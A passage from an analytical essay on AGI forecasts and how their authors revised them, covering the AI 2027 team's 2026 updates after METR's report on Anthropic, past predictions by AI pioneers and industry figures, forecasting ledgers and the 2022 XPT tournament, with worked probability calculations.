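The April forecast relied mostly on time horizons, which are measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo and colleagues had estimated that time horizons doubled every five and a half months. After new measurements, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to four months and Lifland to four and a half.

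Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. It now had to complete 80% of one-year tasks, rather than 80% of three-year tasks, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, this alone brings the date forward by about six months. The change may have been right, but unlike the new measurements, it is a matter of opinion.

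Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that AI would soon automate their work. According to the post, these researchers were "doubling down" in private as well as in public. The authors reasoned that they would have had good reason to doubt an Automated Coder by 2029 if nobody at the companies had expected one. That reasoning is sound, but a repeated prediction is not evidence if the insiders would have made it whatever happened.

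By August the group had come to distrust time horizons, because nobody knew what length of task would correspond to an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on company revenue and another based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. In the simplest version of the uplift method, the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo thought that uplift was 2 at the time, that the doubling took five months and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20:

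5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The full model, which allows AI to speed up its own development, gave him an earlier date.

All these inputs were uncertain. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the first survey covered only heavy users of the company's coding tool, and people may overrate their own productivity. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

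Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave him nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. But the authors concede in a footnote that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose the inputs. They tried to choose them before looking at the results, although Lifland had already seen the results of the simple uplift model. Agreement among three methods is weaker evidence when one person chooses all the inputs than when three people choose them independently.

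The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasters were. Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030. Brendan Halstead, who had joined the forecast, gave it the same chance of arriving by January 2050, and Lifland by October 2070.

### The November forecast

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

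METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It based the estimate on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

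Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Taking 80% of the extra speed gives about the same figure:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

This put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario, although the same group had judged events to be behind the scenario in August. They all now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

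Lifland and colleagues admitted that their model had not led them to expect so large a speed-up. They had published their previous forecast less than three months earlier, and even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They offered several possible explanations for the error but could not settle on one.

To get a new date, they reran the model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because this implied that the acceleration had been growing more slowly. They also tried several simpler methods.

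| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's runs that match the November speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI can do | Late 2027 |
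| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The simpler methods make the forecast rely less on a model that had just failed. But they are far from independent, because they draw heavily on METR's report and on figures from Anthropic.

### Objections and the authors' answers

In mid-2025, a blogger called titotal published the best-known technical critique of the model behind AI 2027. Its authors conceded that a graph they had shared on social media did not closely match a typical run of the model. titotal also persuaded them to drop one of their arguments for superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. The assumption matters a great deal. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of doublings will fit into fifty months.

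The authors also agreed that they should perhaps have left one benchmark out of the model, because their forecast for it was inconsistent with their forecast for time horizons. They defended using a curve that required them to guess a test's maximum score, saying this was better than fitting no curve. In July, Lifland pushed his median for AGI back two years, partly because of corrections to the model. When he and Kokotajlo graded the scenario, they found that time horizons had progressed at 0.66 times the pace on the faulty graph and 1.04 times the pace on a corrected one.

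titotal's critique also bears on the models that came later. In August 2026, Lifland wrote that he had been right to choose a later date than the first model gave, and he again added time for unknown mistakes. He added less than before because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. Three months later the new model turned out to have a large error, and it was in the opposite direction. A forecaster who has been surprised in both directions within two years has good reason to widen the range of dates as well as to move the median.

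The group has changed its milestone from a superhuman coder in April 2025 to an Automated Coder in January 2026 and a Superhuman AI Researcher in November. These changes make its record hard to follow, but they did not cause the move to earlier dates. In August, Lifland expected an Automated Coder in January 2030. In November, he thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Because the second milestone is harder, comparing the two dates understates how much he revised his forecast. The group has also kept one definition of AGI throughout, and its median dates for AGI moved in the same directions as its milestone dates.

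Self-grading is a more serious problem, because the authors chose which predictions to grade and how to average them. In August they stopped counting some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had been among their worst. This makes sense for estimating the current pace, but part of the rise from 65% to 70–90% may come from the new method. By their own figures, AI's contribution to software research early in 2026 was only about 17% of what they had predicted, and a reader who cared mostly about that would be much less impressed by the overall grade.

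To its credit, the AI 2027 team published its calculations in a spreadsheet, and in February it chose one of the less flattering averages. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, or a median of 84%. It would still be better to have independent graders score the predictions.

The November forecast depends on evidence that outsiders cannot examine. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kind of material was missing, but it warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

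Anthropic had an interest in the result. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the company was preparing to go public, and investors may like to hear that its products are improving quickly. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it free access to their models.

The authors wrote "if they're right" about METR's estimate, and much depends on that condition. Suppose that a speed-up as large as 1.7 really had a 4% chance. Suppose also that METR would report one 80% of the time if it existed, and 5% of the time by mistake if it did not. After such a report, the chance that the speed-up is real would be

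(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.05) = 40%

If METR would make this mistake only 1% of the time, the chance is 77%. These error rates are invented, and the authors also had good reason to distrust the 4%. But the example shows that forecasters need very reliable evidence to believe in an event they thought very unlikely. METR's lower figure of 1.3 would leave an AI-driven speed-up of only about 1.24.

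The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings and then had doubts. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which is more valuable when AI makes researchers more productive. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a large part of the explanation, but had not ruled out more computing power for experiments. If that accounts for much of the acceleration, AI's share is smaller than 80%.

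Tadepalli also doubts the informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their work up to twelve times faster. He calculates that even a factor of seven would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI's researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their latest models, their answers implied a factor of about 1.3. However, they were comparing those models with an older one, GPT-5.2, rather than with having no AI, which makes the lower figure weaker evidence against the Anthropic estimates.

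He also objects to the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI. An AI that can improve AI might still lack data on law, medicine or management, and METR's report contains no evidence about how hard such data would be to get. This objection weakens the 35% to 65% for TED-AI but does not affect the forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

### The record against the four tests

Kokotajlo lowered his probability of AGI by a fixed date after a year of disappointing progress, as he should have. In April 2025 he thought AGI had at least an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028, but by January 2026 his median was December 2030. He raised his probability for 2028 again only after progress in 2026 surprised him, and his group said what the surprises were.

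The revisions also went in both directions, before the scenario as well as after it. Kokotajlo's median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, though the group worked out the oldest figures from other probabilities he had given. It then moved to 2028 in February 2025. The time remaining until his median also varied, from about two and a half years at the start of 2025 to almost five in January 2026 and a little over three by April.

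The order of the changes is less reassuring. Since the start of 2025, Kokotajlo has moved his forecast later four times and then earlier three times, so five of the six moves after the first went in the same direction as the one before. Nordhaus took such runs as a sign that forecasters were absorbing news too slowly. Seven moves are too few to show that Kokotajlo was slow. Seven coin tosses would produce at least five repeats about one time in nine, and the passing of time accounts for some of the later dates.

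The group has kept its AGI milestone fairly consistent, but has been less consistent with the coding and research milestones it now emphasizes. It was also late to clarify an important condition. Until August 2026, its published materials implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, while some authors were assuming there would be none. The forecasts now apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

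A missed forecast should also make forecasters somewhat more confident in the rival view. In 2025, that view was that AI would speed up its own development less than the scenario had suggested. The authors built this into their new model and moved their dates by years, then accepted in November 2026 that they had moved them too far. They have kept their broader belief that superintelligence might come soon, but nothing in 2025 or 2026 was strong evidence against it.

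These changes count as revisions rather than postponements under the definitions used for failed prophecies, because the authors published their old and new figures, gave reasons and admitted particular errors. They may still have overreacted in November. The update, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", was written in a hurry, while its authors were urging companies to pause or slow their work. People who are campaigning for a pause may be quicker to accept evidence that AI is moving fast. We can't tell from the record whether the authors would have moved their dates back as far and as quickly if METR had found no acceleration.

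All of the 2027 dates are still open in December 2026. If TED-AI has not arrived by 1 January 2028, an author who gave it 35% will have a Brier score of 0.12, and one who gave it 65% will have a score of 0.42. If it has arrived, the scores will be reversed. If a Superhuman AI Researcher does not arrive in 2027, that forecast will be easier to call a miss, because all of the update's authors thought it more likely than not.

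A deliberate slowdown in AI development would leave these forecasts untested. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026. The forecasters said in advance that their dates assumed no such slowdown, so they could fairly cite one to explain a missed date, but they would need to show that it was large enough to account for the delay.

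## What other forecasters did when their AGI dates passed

Few AGI forecasts have been publicly revised as often as *AI 2027*. Most forecasters gave only a sentence in a lecture, book or interview, often without a probability. Some later explained the miss, some named a new date, and no one has collected any response from the others.

### The founders of AI

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, begins with forecasts by the researchers who founded the field. The table also lists the confidence they expressed.

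| Forecast | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | None given | Missed; Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1965: machines will be able to do any work a man can do by 1985 | None given | Missed |
| I. J. Good, 1965: someone will build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century | "More probable than not" | Missed |
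| Marvin Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | None given | Missed, if a generation is thirty years |
| Minsky, 1970 (disputed): a machine will have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years | None given | Missed |
| Hans Moravec, 1988: computers will have humanlike abilities by about 2010 | "Confident" | Missed |

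People often conflate Simon's two forecasts. The chess prediction comes from a lecture that he and Newell published in *Operations Research* in 1958 (Conversable Economist, 2020). In the same lecture, they said that machines would eventually handle every kind of problem the human mind had tackled. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* notes that they gave no explicit date for this. Simon gave one in 1965, in a book that The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions identifies as *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*.

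According to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, Simon acknowledged that his chess forecast had been off by a factor of four, because it took forty years instead of ten. An obituary reposted in the Computer Chess Club Archives says the prediction came back to haunt him. His answer was also the "off-on-timing" defence, although in 1957 he had left no room for a later date. Neither account mentions any reply about his 1965 forecast, which was much closer to a prediction of AGI. If that forecast were wrong by the same factor, machines would be able to do all human work by 2045.

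By 1982, fifteen years into a forecast of about thirty, Minsky had changed his tone and was calling AI one of the hardest problems "science has ever undertaken", according to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This comes close to revising the forecast, although he gave no new date. Without better evidence, the 1970 remark that *Life* magazine attributed to him should not count against him, because he said the magazine had misquoted him. The Archive lists the remark without mentioning the dispute.

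Good's miss is the least embarrassing of the group, because "more probable than not" could mean only 51%. Moravec's is the most instructive. According to the Archive, computers became as powerful as he expected but did not acquire humanlike abilities as a result. After 2010, a believer could fairly go on trusting the trend in computing power, but not the assumption that it would be enough. The Archive does not include what either man said afterwards, so it cannot be used to classify their responses.

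### Elon Musk's successive dates

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI, has repeatedly predicted when superhuman AI would arrive. These are some of his main predictions.

| When Musk said it | What AI would do | By when | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Be "vastly smarter than humans" | Mid-2025 | Missed |
| Before April 2024 | Reach "full" AGI | 2029 | Open |
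| April 2024 | Be smarter than any one human | "Probably" around the end of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2026 | Be smarter than any human | Perhaps the end of 2026, "no later than" 2027 | Open |
| August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | Open |
| September 2026 | Surpass people in every field | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | Open |

In a 2020 interview with the *New York Times*, Elon Musk predicted that AI would overtake humans in less than five years (Cuthbertson, 2020, *Elon Musk claims AI will overtake humans 'in less than five years'*). He added that this did not mean "everything goes to hell in five years". He then moved the date to 2029, and back to 2025 in an interview with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. His reason for the earlier date was that the chip shortage was easing (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans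 by next year*).

After 2025 had passed, Musk gave the World Economic Forum two new dates, which NDTV reported in *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026). The September forecast is from Jin (2026), *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) compares Musk's April 2024 and August 2026 forecasts and concludes that Musk "quietly" pushed the date back by two years. The milestone changed a little, since the newer version leaves out physical work but requires superhuman skill at everything else. Even so, this is the clearest case of postponement among well-known AGI forecasters. Musk's new statements resemble the old ones, and he doesn't mention the miss in any of them. His wording also became firmer, from "probably" to "no later than", which might be doubling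 down in the weaker sense, but a change of phrase in spoken remarks is a poor measure of confidence.

Musk has also repeatedly said that AI is about five years from exceeding all of humanity combined. He gave this estimate in April 2024, in January 2026 ("call it 5 years from now") and in an interview that July. Someone who gives an event the same chance every year can honestly keep repeating such an estimate, but Musk has not published probabilities that would show whether he reasons this way.

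### Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Ray Kurzweil has kept to 2029 for human-level AI since 1999, and to about 2045 for the "singularity", when machine intelligence accelerates beyond human understanding. Both dates are open. A date that never moves may look like stubbornness or like good judgement, and elementary probability shows how much it demands. Suppose that in 1999 someone gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within thirty years, spread evenly, and the other 50% to "later or never". After 27 years without AGI, the chance for the last three should have fallen to

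(0.5 × 3) / (30 − 27 × 0.5) ≈ 9%

A forecaster would need to have seen a great deal of progress in AI to still think AGI by 2029 more likely than not. That progress has happened, so Kurzweil's unchanged forecast is not evidence that he ignores events, though it would have been harder to defend in 2010.

His forecasts for 2019 did worse. The Archive marks him wrong for saying that computers would routinely pass the Turing test that year by convincing judges in conversation that they were human. But the part of its quotation about the Turing test seems to come from his chapter on 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a demanding version of the test by 2029, and the bet is still running.

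Yudkowsky made his early forecasts as a young man who wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible. In 2001 he guessed that a self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". He has since disowned his writing from those years and told readers to treat it as obsolete. He now declines to name dates.

His abandonment of the forecast was unusually complete, since he also came to think that the AI he had hoped for would kill everyone. But he still believed that such an AI was coming. John Wroe, who revived Joanna Southcott's movement after two failed prophecies, also replaced a date with a period of no fixed length. A believer who has learned that dates are unreliable has good reason to stop giving them, but outsiders then lose the easiest way to check the belief.

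### The heads of AI companies

In February 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would amount to a new country of highly intelligent people "possibly by 2026 or 2027", and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Anthropic calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Redwood Research reports that the company still held the forecast that September. A miss in 2027 would count for little because Amodei said only "possibly", but if such AI hasn't arrived by 1 January 2031, that would count seriously against the forecast.

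Amodei's shorter-term forecasts are easier to grade. AI Forecast Ledger's public scorecard, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), marks him wrong for predicting that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. It also marks OpenAI's Sam Altman wrong for predicting that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, would join the workforce that year.

Altman's forecasts have since become bolder, and he has admitted to erring in the opposite direction, by expecting too little. Marcus quotes him telling an interviewer in September 2026 that a year earlier he had not expected a "short-term trajectory to superintelligence", but now thought it might happen. Marcus considers this absurd, because thirteen months earlier Altman had been saying that GPT-5 could do anything a person with a PhD could. The two statements are compatible, since an AI could match experts in many subjects and still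 be far from surpassing everyone at everything. Altman stated his old view, his new view and his mistake, but he gave no probabilities, so nobody can say how far his view moved.

### After GPT-5 disappointed people

Many people had expected OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be a large advance, so its reception is the best natural test of how believers in near-term AGI react to bad news. According to Heaven, they simply moved their dates back, but one careful forecaster's written record is more informative than this account.

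Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025. He explained that this might have meant AI completing software tasks of eight hours about half the time by August. METR measured GPT-5 at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Task lengths were doubling about every 135 days that year, so GPT-5 was

135 × log₂(8 / 2.28) ≈ 244 days

or eight months, behind the fast scenario. Greenblatt accordingly lowered his chance of early automation. He also noticed that 135 days was quicker than the long-run figure of about 210. A year that disappointed enthusiasts was still faster than the historical trend, so it gave him no reason to conclude that progress had stalled.

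Commenters on the forum LessWrong who had followed the *AI 2027* scenario closely reacted in a similar way, counting the result against it. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion of the same measurements, one commenter noted that GPT-5 could complete 25-minute tasks 80% of the time, while a graph from the *AI 2027* team showed AI reaching four-hour tasks at that success rate by the end of the year. The commenter called this strong evidence against the team's model and could not see how any model released that year would be eight times better than GPT-5. Another pointed out that coding-test scores were also behind the scenario.

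The mood stayed subdued through the autumn. *Andrej Karpathy* (Willison, 2025) summarizes an October interview in which Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said AGI was still a decade away and the "year of agents" would probably take a decade too.

Later evidence pointed the other way. By April 2026, AI could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Most forecasters had expected that at the end of the year. Three hours was about seven times GPT-5's figure. Eight months earlier, the commenter had doubted that an eightfold gain could come by December. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) announced an update in the same direction as this evidence, predicting that by the end of the year AI would complete half of software tasks that take a person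 years, if they were easy to check and needed few new ideas.

Later events therefore went against the forecasters who postponed their AGI dates in August 2025. That does not make the change a mistake, because they had to judge by the evidence they had. The change also counts against the charge that they never respond to bad news.

### What happened to the Metaculus forecast

Metaculus is a website that combines many users' forecasts. Its main AGI question is when someone will announce a system that can pass several tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car. In 2020 the median forecast was around 2070, but by the end of 2024 it had fallen to 2031.

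The passage of time alone would have pushed the median Metaculus date later, so its move to roughly four decades earlier must reflect news about AI, a change in who was answering, or both. If people who expected AGI soon joined Metaculus after ChatGPT appeared, the median could have moved without anyone changing their mind. A crowd's median is therefore better evidence of what informed people think at a given time than of how individuals respond to a surprise.

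A separate Metaculus question concerns "weakly general AI", which has to pass an easier set of tests. AI Forecast Ledger lists a 2028 date for it as pending. *The Wire* (2026), the site's news page, links stories to this question, including one in which GPT-6.2 Astra identified the maker of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. The question's fixed tests include nothing like this, so the feat is impressive but cannot settle the question.

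### The earlier dates of November 2026

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled changed the minds of many people besides Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved furthest in public. In June 2025 he was sceptical about the next few years, mainly because AI models could not learn on the job. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he put even odds on AI handling a tax return from start to finish by 2028, and on it learning on the job as well as a human office worker by 2032. Early in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could plausibly come in 2027.

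Neither of Patel's 2025 dates had passed, so he was not explaining away a missed forecast. He cited METR's estimate, OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on how much their researchers use AI, and, above all, AI's progress in mathematics. In two years, AI had gone from failing at school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem. He argued that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is good at, because researchers can quickly measure whether an idea works.

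Patel has also kept most of his earlier objection. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that current AI is worse than people at almost everything and still can't do his video editing. But he no longer thinks people will have to solve the remaining problems themselves. In the terms used for failed prophecies, this is a revision of one step in an argument he had already published.

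Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board. On Patel's podcast in 2023, he put the chance of extremely powerful AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He puts the chance of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%.

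Christiano's forecast will be easy to misreport as a failed prophecy. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by November 2027, the outcome he thought twice as likely will have occurred, and his Brier score will be 0.11. But if he kept saying "one in three within a year" for several years without lowering the figure or giving new reasons for it, he should explain why.

Others changed their forecasts less or disagreed about what the report meant. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) made a "strong update" towards an early date for automated AI research, but only a moderate one towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), gave an intelligence explosion before 2029 about a 20% chance, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040.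 He also made predictions that anyone can check in a year, including that AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these changes but complained that they came months late. Mowshowitz (2026) asks in *Quickly, There's No Time* what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to find, given what the company was already saying about its own pace. By the principle of conservation of expected evidence, someone who fully expected METR to confirm the company's figures should hardly have changed their forecast when it did. A big change implies that the person had expected METR to find something less dramatic, or had never taken the company's figures into account.

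This complaint applies less to Patel than to the others, because he was also responding to three months of results in mathematics. Still, these forecasters were all reacting to the same report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

Two months earlier, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had offered a less flattering explanation in *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026). He thinks the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies any worry about AI. He recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 "did not arrive in the forecasted timelines", and says that the step from today's anxiety to extinction "feels very religious". He may be right about the culture, but he names no forecaster, date or probability from those years, so his remark cannot show that anyone's forecast failed.

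### Incentives and bets

Forecasters can benefit financially from predicting an early date. Morris observes that Musk often names dates that prove too early, particularly for things his companies sell. When Musk brought his AGI date forward in April 2024, xAI was seeking investment at a valuation of up to $18 billion. Marcus thinks journalists should question Musk's motives as political reporters would, and that Musk's errors always help his companies' share prices.

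Company leaders have not been as unreliable as this suggests. Todd compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found the leaders only slightly too optimistic. He estimated that someone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well. Critics have interests too. Marcus is known for doubting AI, and he did his own scoring when he reported in September 2026 that AI had solved "approximately zero" of his ten test tasks. Forecasters' motives are a good reason to check their forecasts against the record, but knowing those motives is not a substitute for checking.

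A bet makes it costly to say what one does not believe. Marcus says he offered Musk a million dollars on both the 2024 and 2026 forecasts and received no reply. At even stakes, someone who gives an event probability p expects to gain

(2p − 1) × stake

If Musk's "probably" meant 60%, he could have expected to gain $200,000 by accepting the bet. His silence is only weak evidence that he does not believe his forecast, because a million dollars is a trivial sum to him and accepting would have given a critic publicity.

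Another problem with bets about catastrophe is that someone who expects the world to end, as Camping's followers did, has no use for winnings afterwards. In 2017 Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan got round this by paying the believer first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. These terms are equivalent to a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who merely wanted to borrow money might accept them, so the bet is weak evidence of how likely Yudkowsky thought the end was. It would be stronger evidence if the terms were much worse for anyone who does not expect a catastrophe.

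### Ledgers of predictions

As of September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its eleven forecasts and judged one of the five correct. This 20% success rate is not a reliable estimate for AI forecasts in general, because the site says it chooses "the loudest public predictions about AI", and predictions are often loud because they are extreme.

The 20% also excludes the other six forecasts. If all of them come true, the rate will be 64%, and if none do, it will be 9%. Forecasts with the nearest dates tend to be settled first and are usually the boldest, which biases the rate downward. There is also some upward bias, because a forecast can come true before its deadline but cannot fail until then.

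The grades also depend on the wording. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. The ledger marks this as missed, partly because the number of American radiologists rose by 17%, from 30,723 to 36,024, between 2014 and 2023. The increase shows that his advice was bad, but it doesn't test his forecast about capability, that AI would read scans better than radiologists by 2021.

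The ledger makes the opposite mistake with its one success, crediting Yudkowsky with predicting, in a disagreement with Christiano, that an AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's system did so with 35 points out of 42. But Yudkowsky had given this a probability of at least 16%, and Christiano 8%. If Yudkowsky meant 16%, their Brier scores were 0.71 and 0.85. He was closer, but the ledger counts as a correct prediction an event that both had thought unlikely.

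The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions cannot show how often forecasts fail, because it sorts them into failed and still open, with no category for those that came true. Some of the failures it lists are also doubtful. It marks Vernor Vinge's forecast as failed in 2023, although he had allowed until 2030. It also counts a remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng that gave no date, only "the near future".

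A fairer record would come from asking everyone the same questions before anyone knows the answers. The LEAP forecasting panel does this with AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). Todd joined in August 2025 and later published his own results. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He had forecast 23% on a programming test by the same date, and AI reached 53% a year early. Three of the five results fell within the ranges he had given. In the other two, AI improved much faster than he had predicted.

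Todd says he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024 because he did not know whether the faster progress would last. He says he corrected this by the end of 2025. His results show how much the impression that forecasts constantly fail depends on which ones someone chose to write down, but they do not show that anyone's AGI date is right, because they concern test scores, revenue and the use of AI at work.

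## Forecasts that AGI was far away, and how their holders responded

Someone who expects AGI in 2060 may wait decades to find out whether they were right. But many people who expected slow progress also gave probabilities for earlier milestones, and AI has reached a good number of these well before they expected. Some of these forecasters have since stated their views publicly again, so we can see whether they changed their minds.

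### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament had four stages over four months, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

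By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
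| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

A forecast of 2.3% for the gold medal has a Brier score of 0.95, slightly worse than the 0.90 of someone who had been 95% sure that AGI would arrive by the end of 2025. The experts' forecast of 8.6% has a score of 0.84, which is not much better.

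The four misses are less damning than four independent errors would be, because a forecaster who failed to foresee how quickly language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both technologies, so their better record on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

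The tournament's long-range AI forecasts are still open. Superforecasters gave "advanced AI" a 50% chance of existing by 2060. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. They gave a 3.75% chance by 2070 to "transformative AI", defined as growth of more than 15% in the world economy in a year. Analysts then put the superforecasters' own estimates of computing costs and spending into Ajeya Cotra's model and got a chance of about 35% for transformative AI by 2070, so the superforecasters evidently did not believe the model. The amount of computing a dollar buys is already outside their 90% range.

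How much the gold medal should have changed these long-range views depends on what each person thought it would mean. Suppose that a superforecaster was 90% confident in a slow view of AI, on which a gold medal by 2025 had a 1% chance, and gave the other 10% to a fast view, on which it had a 14% chance. Together these give

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 14% = 2.3%

After the gold medal, confidence in the slow view should fall to

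(0.9 × 1%) / 2.3% ≈ 39%

A superforecaster who considered school competitions weak evidence about AGI could reasonably have changed their views much less. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks, so the misses don't show whose view of the distant future is more credible. The forecasts stopped in 2022, so they don't show how participants reacted to the news.

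### A panel that answered the same question twice

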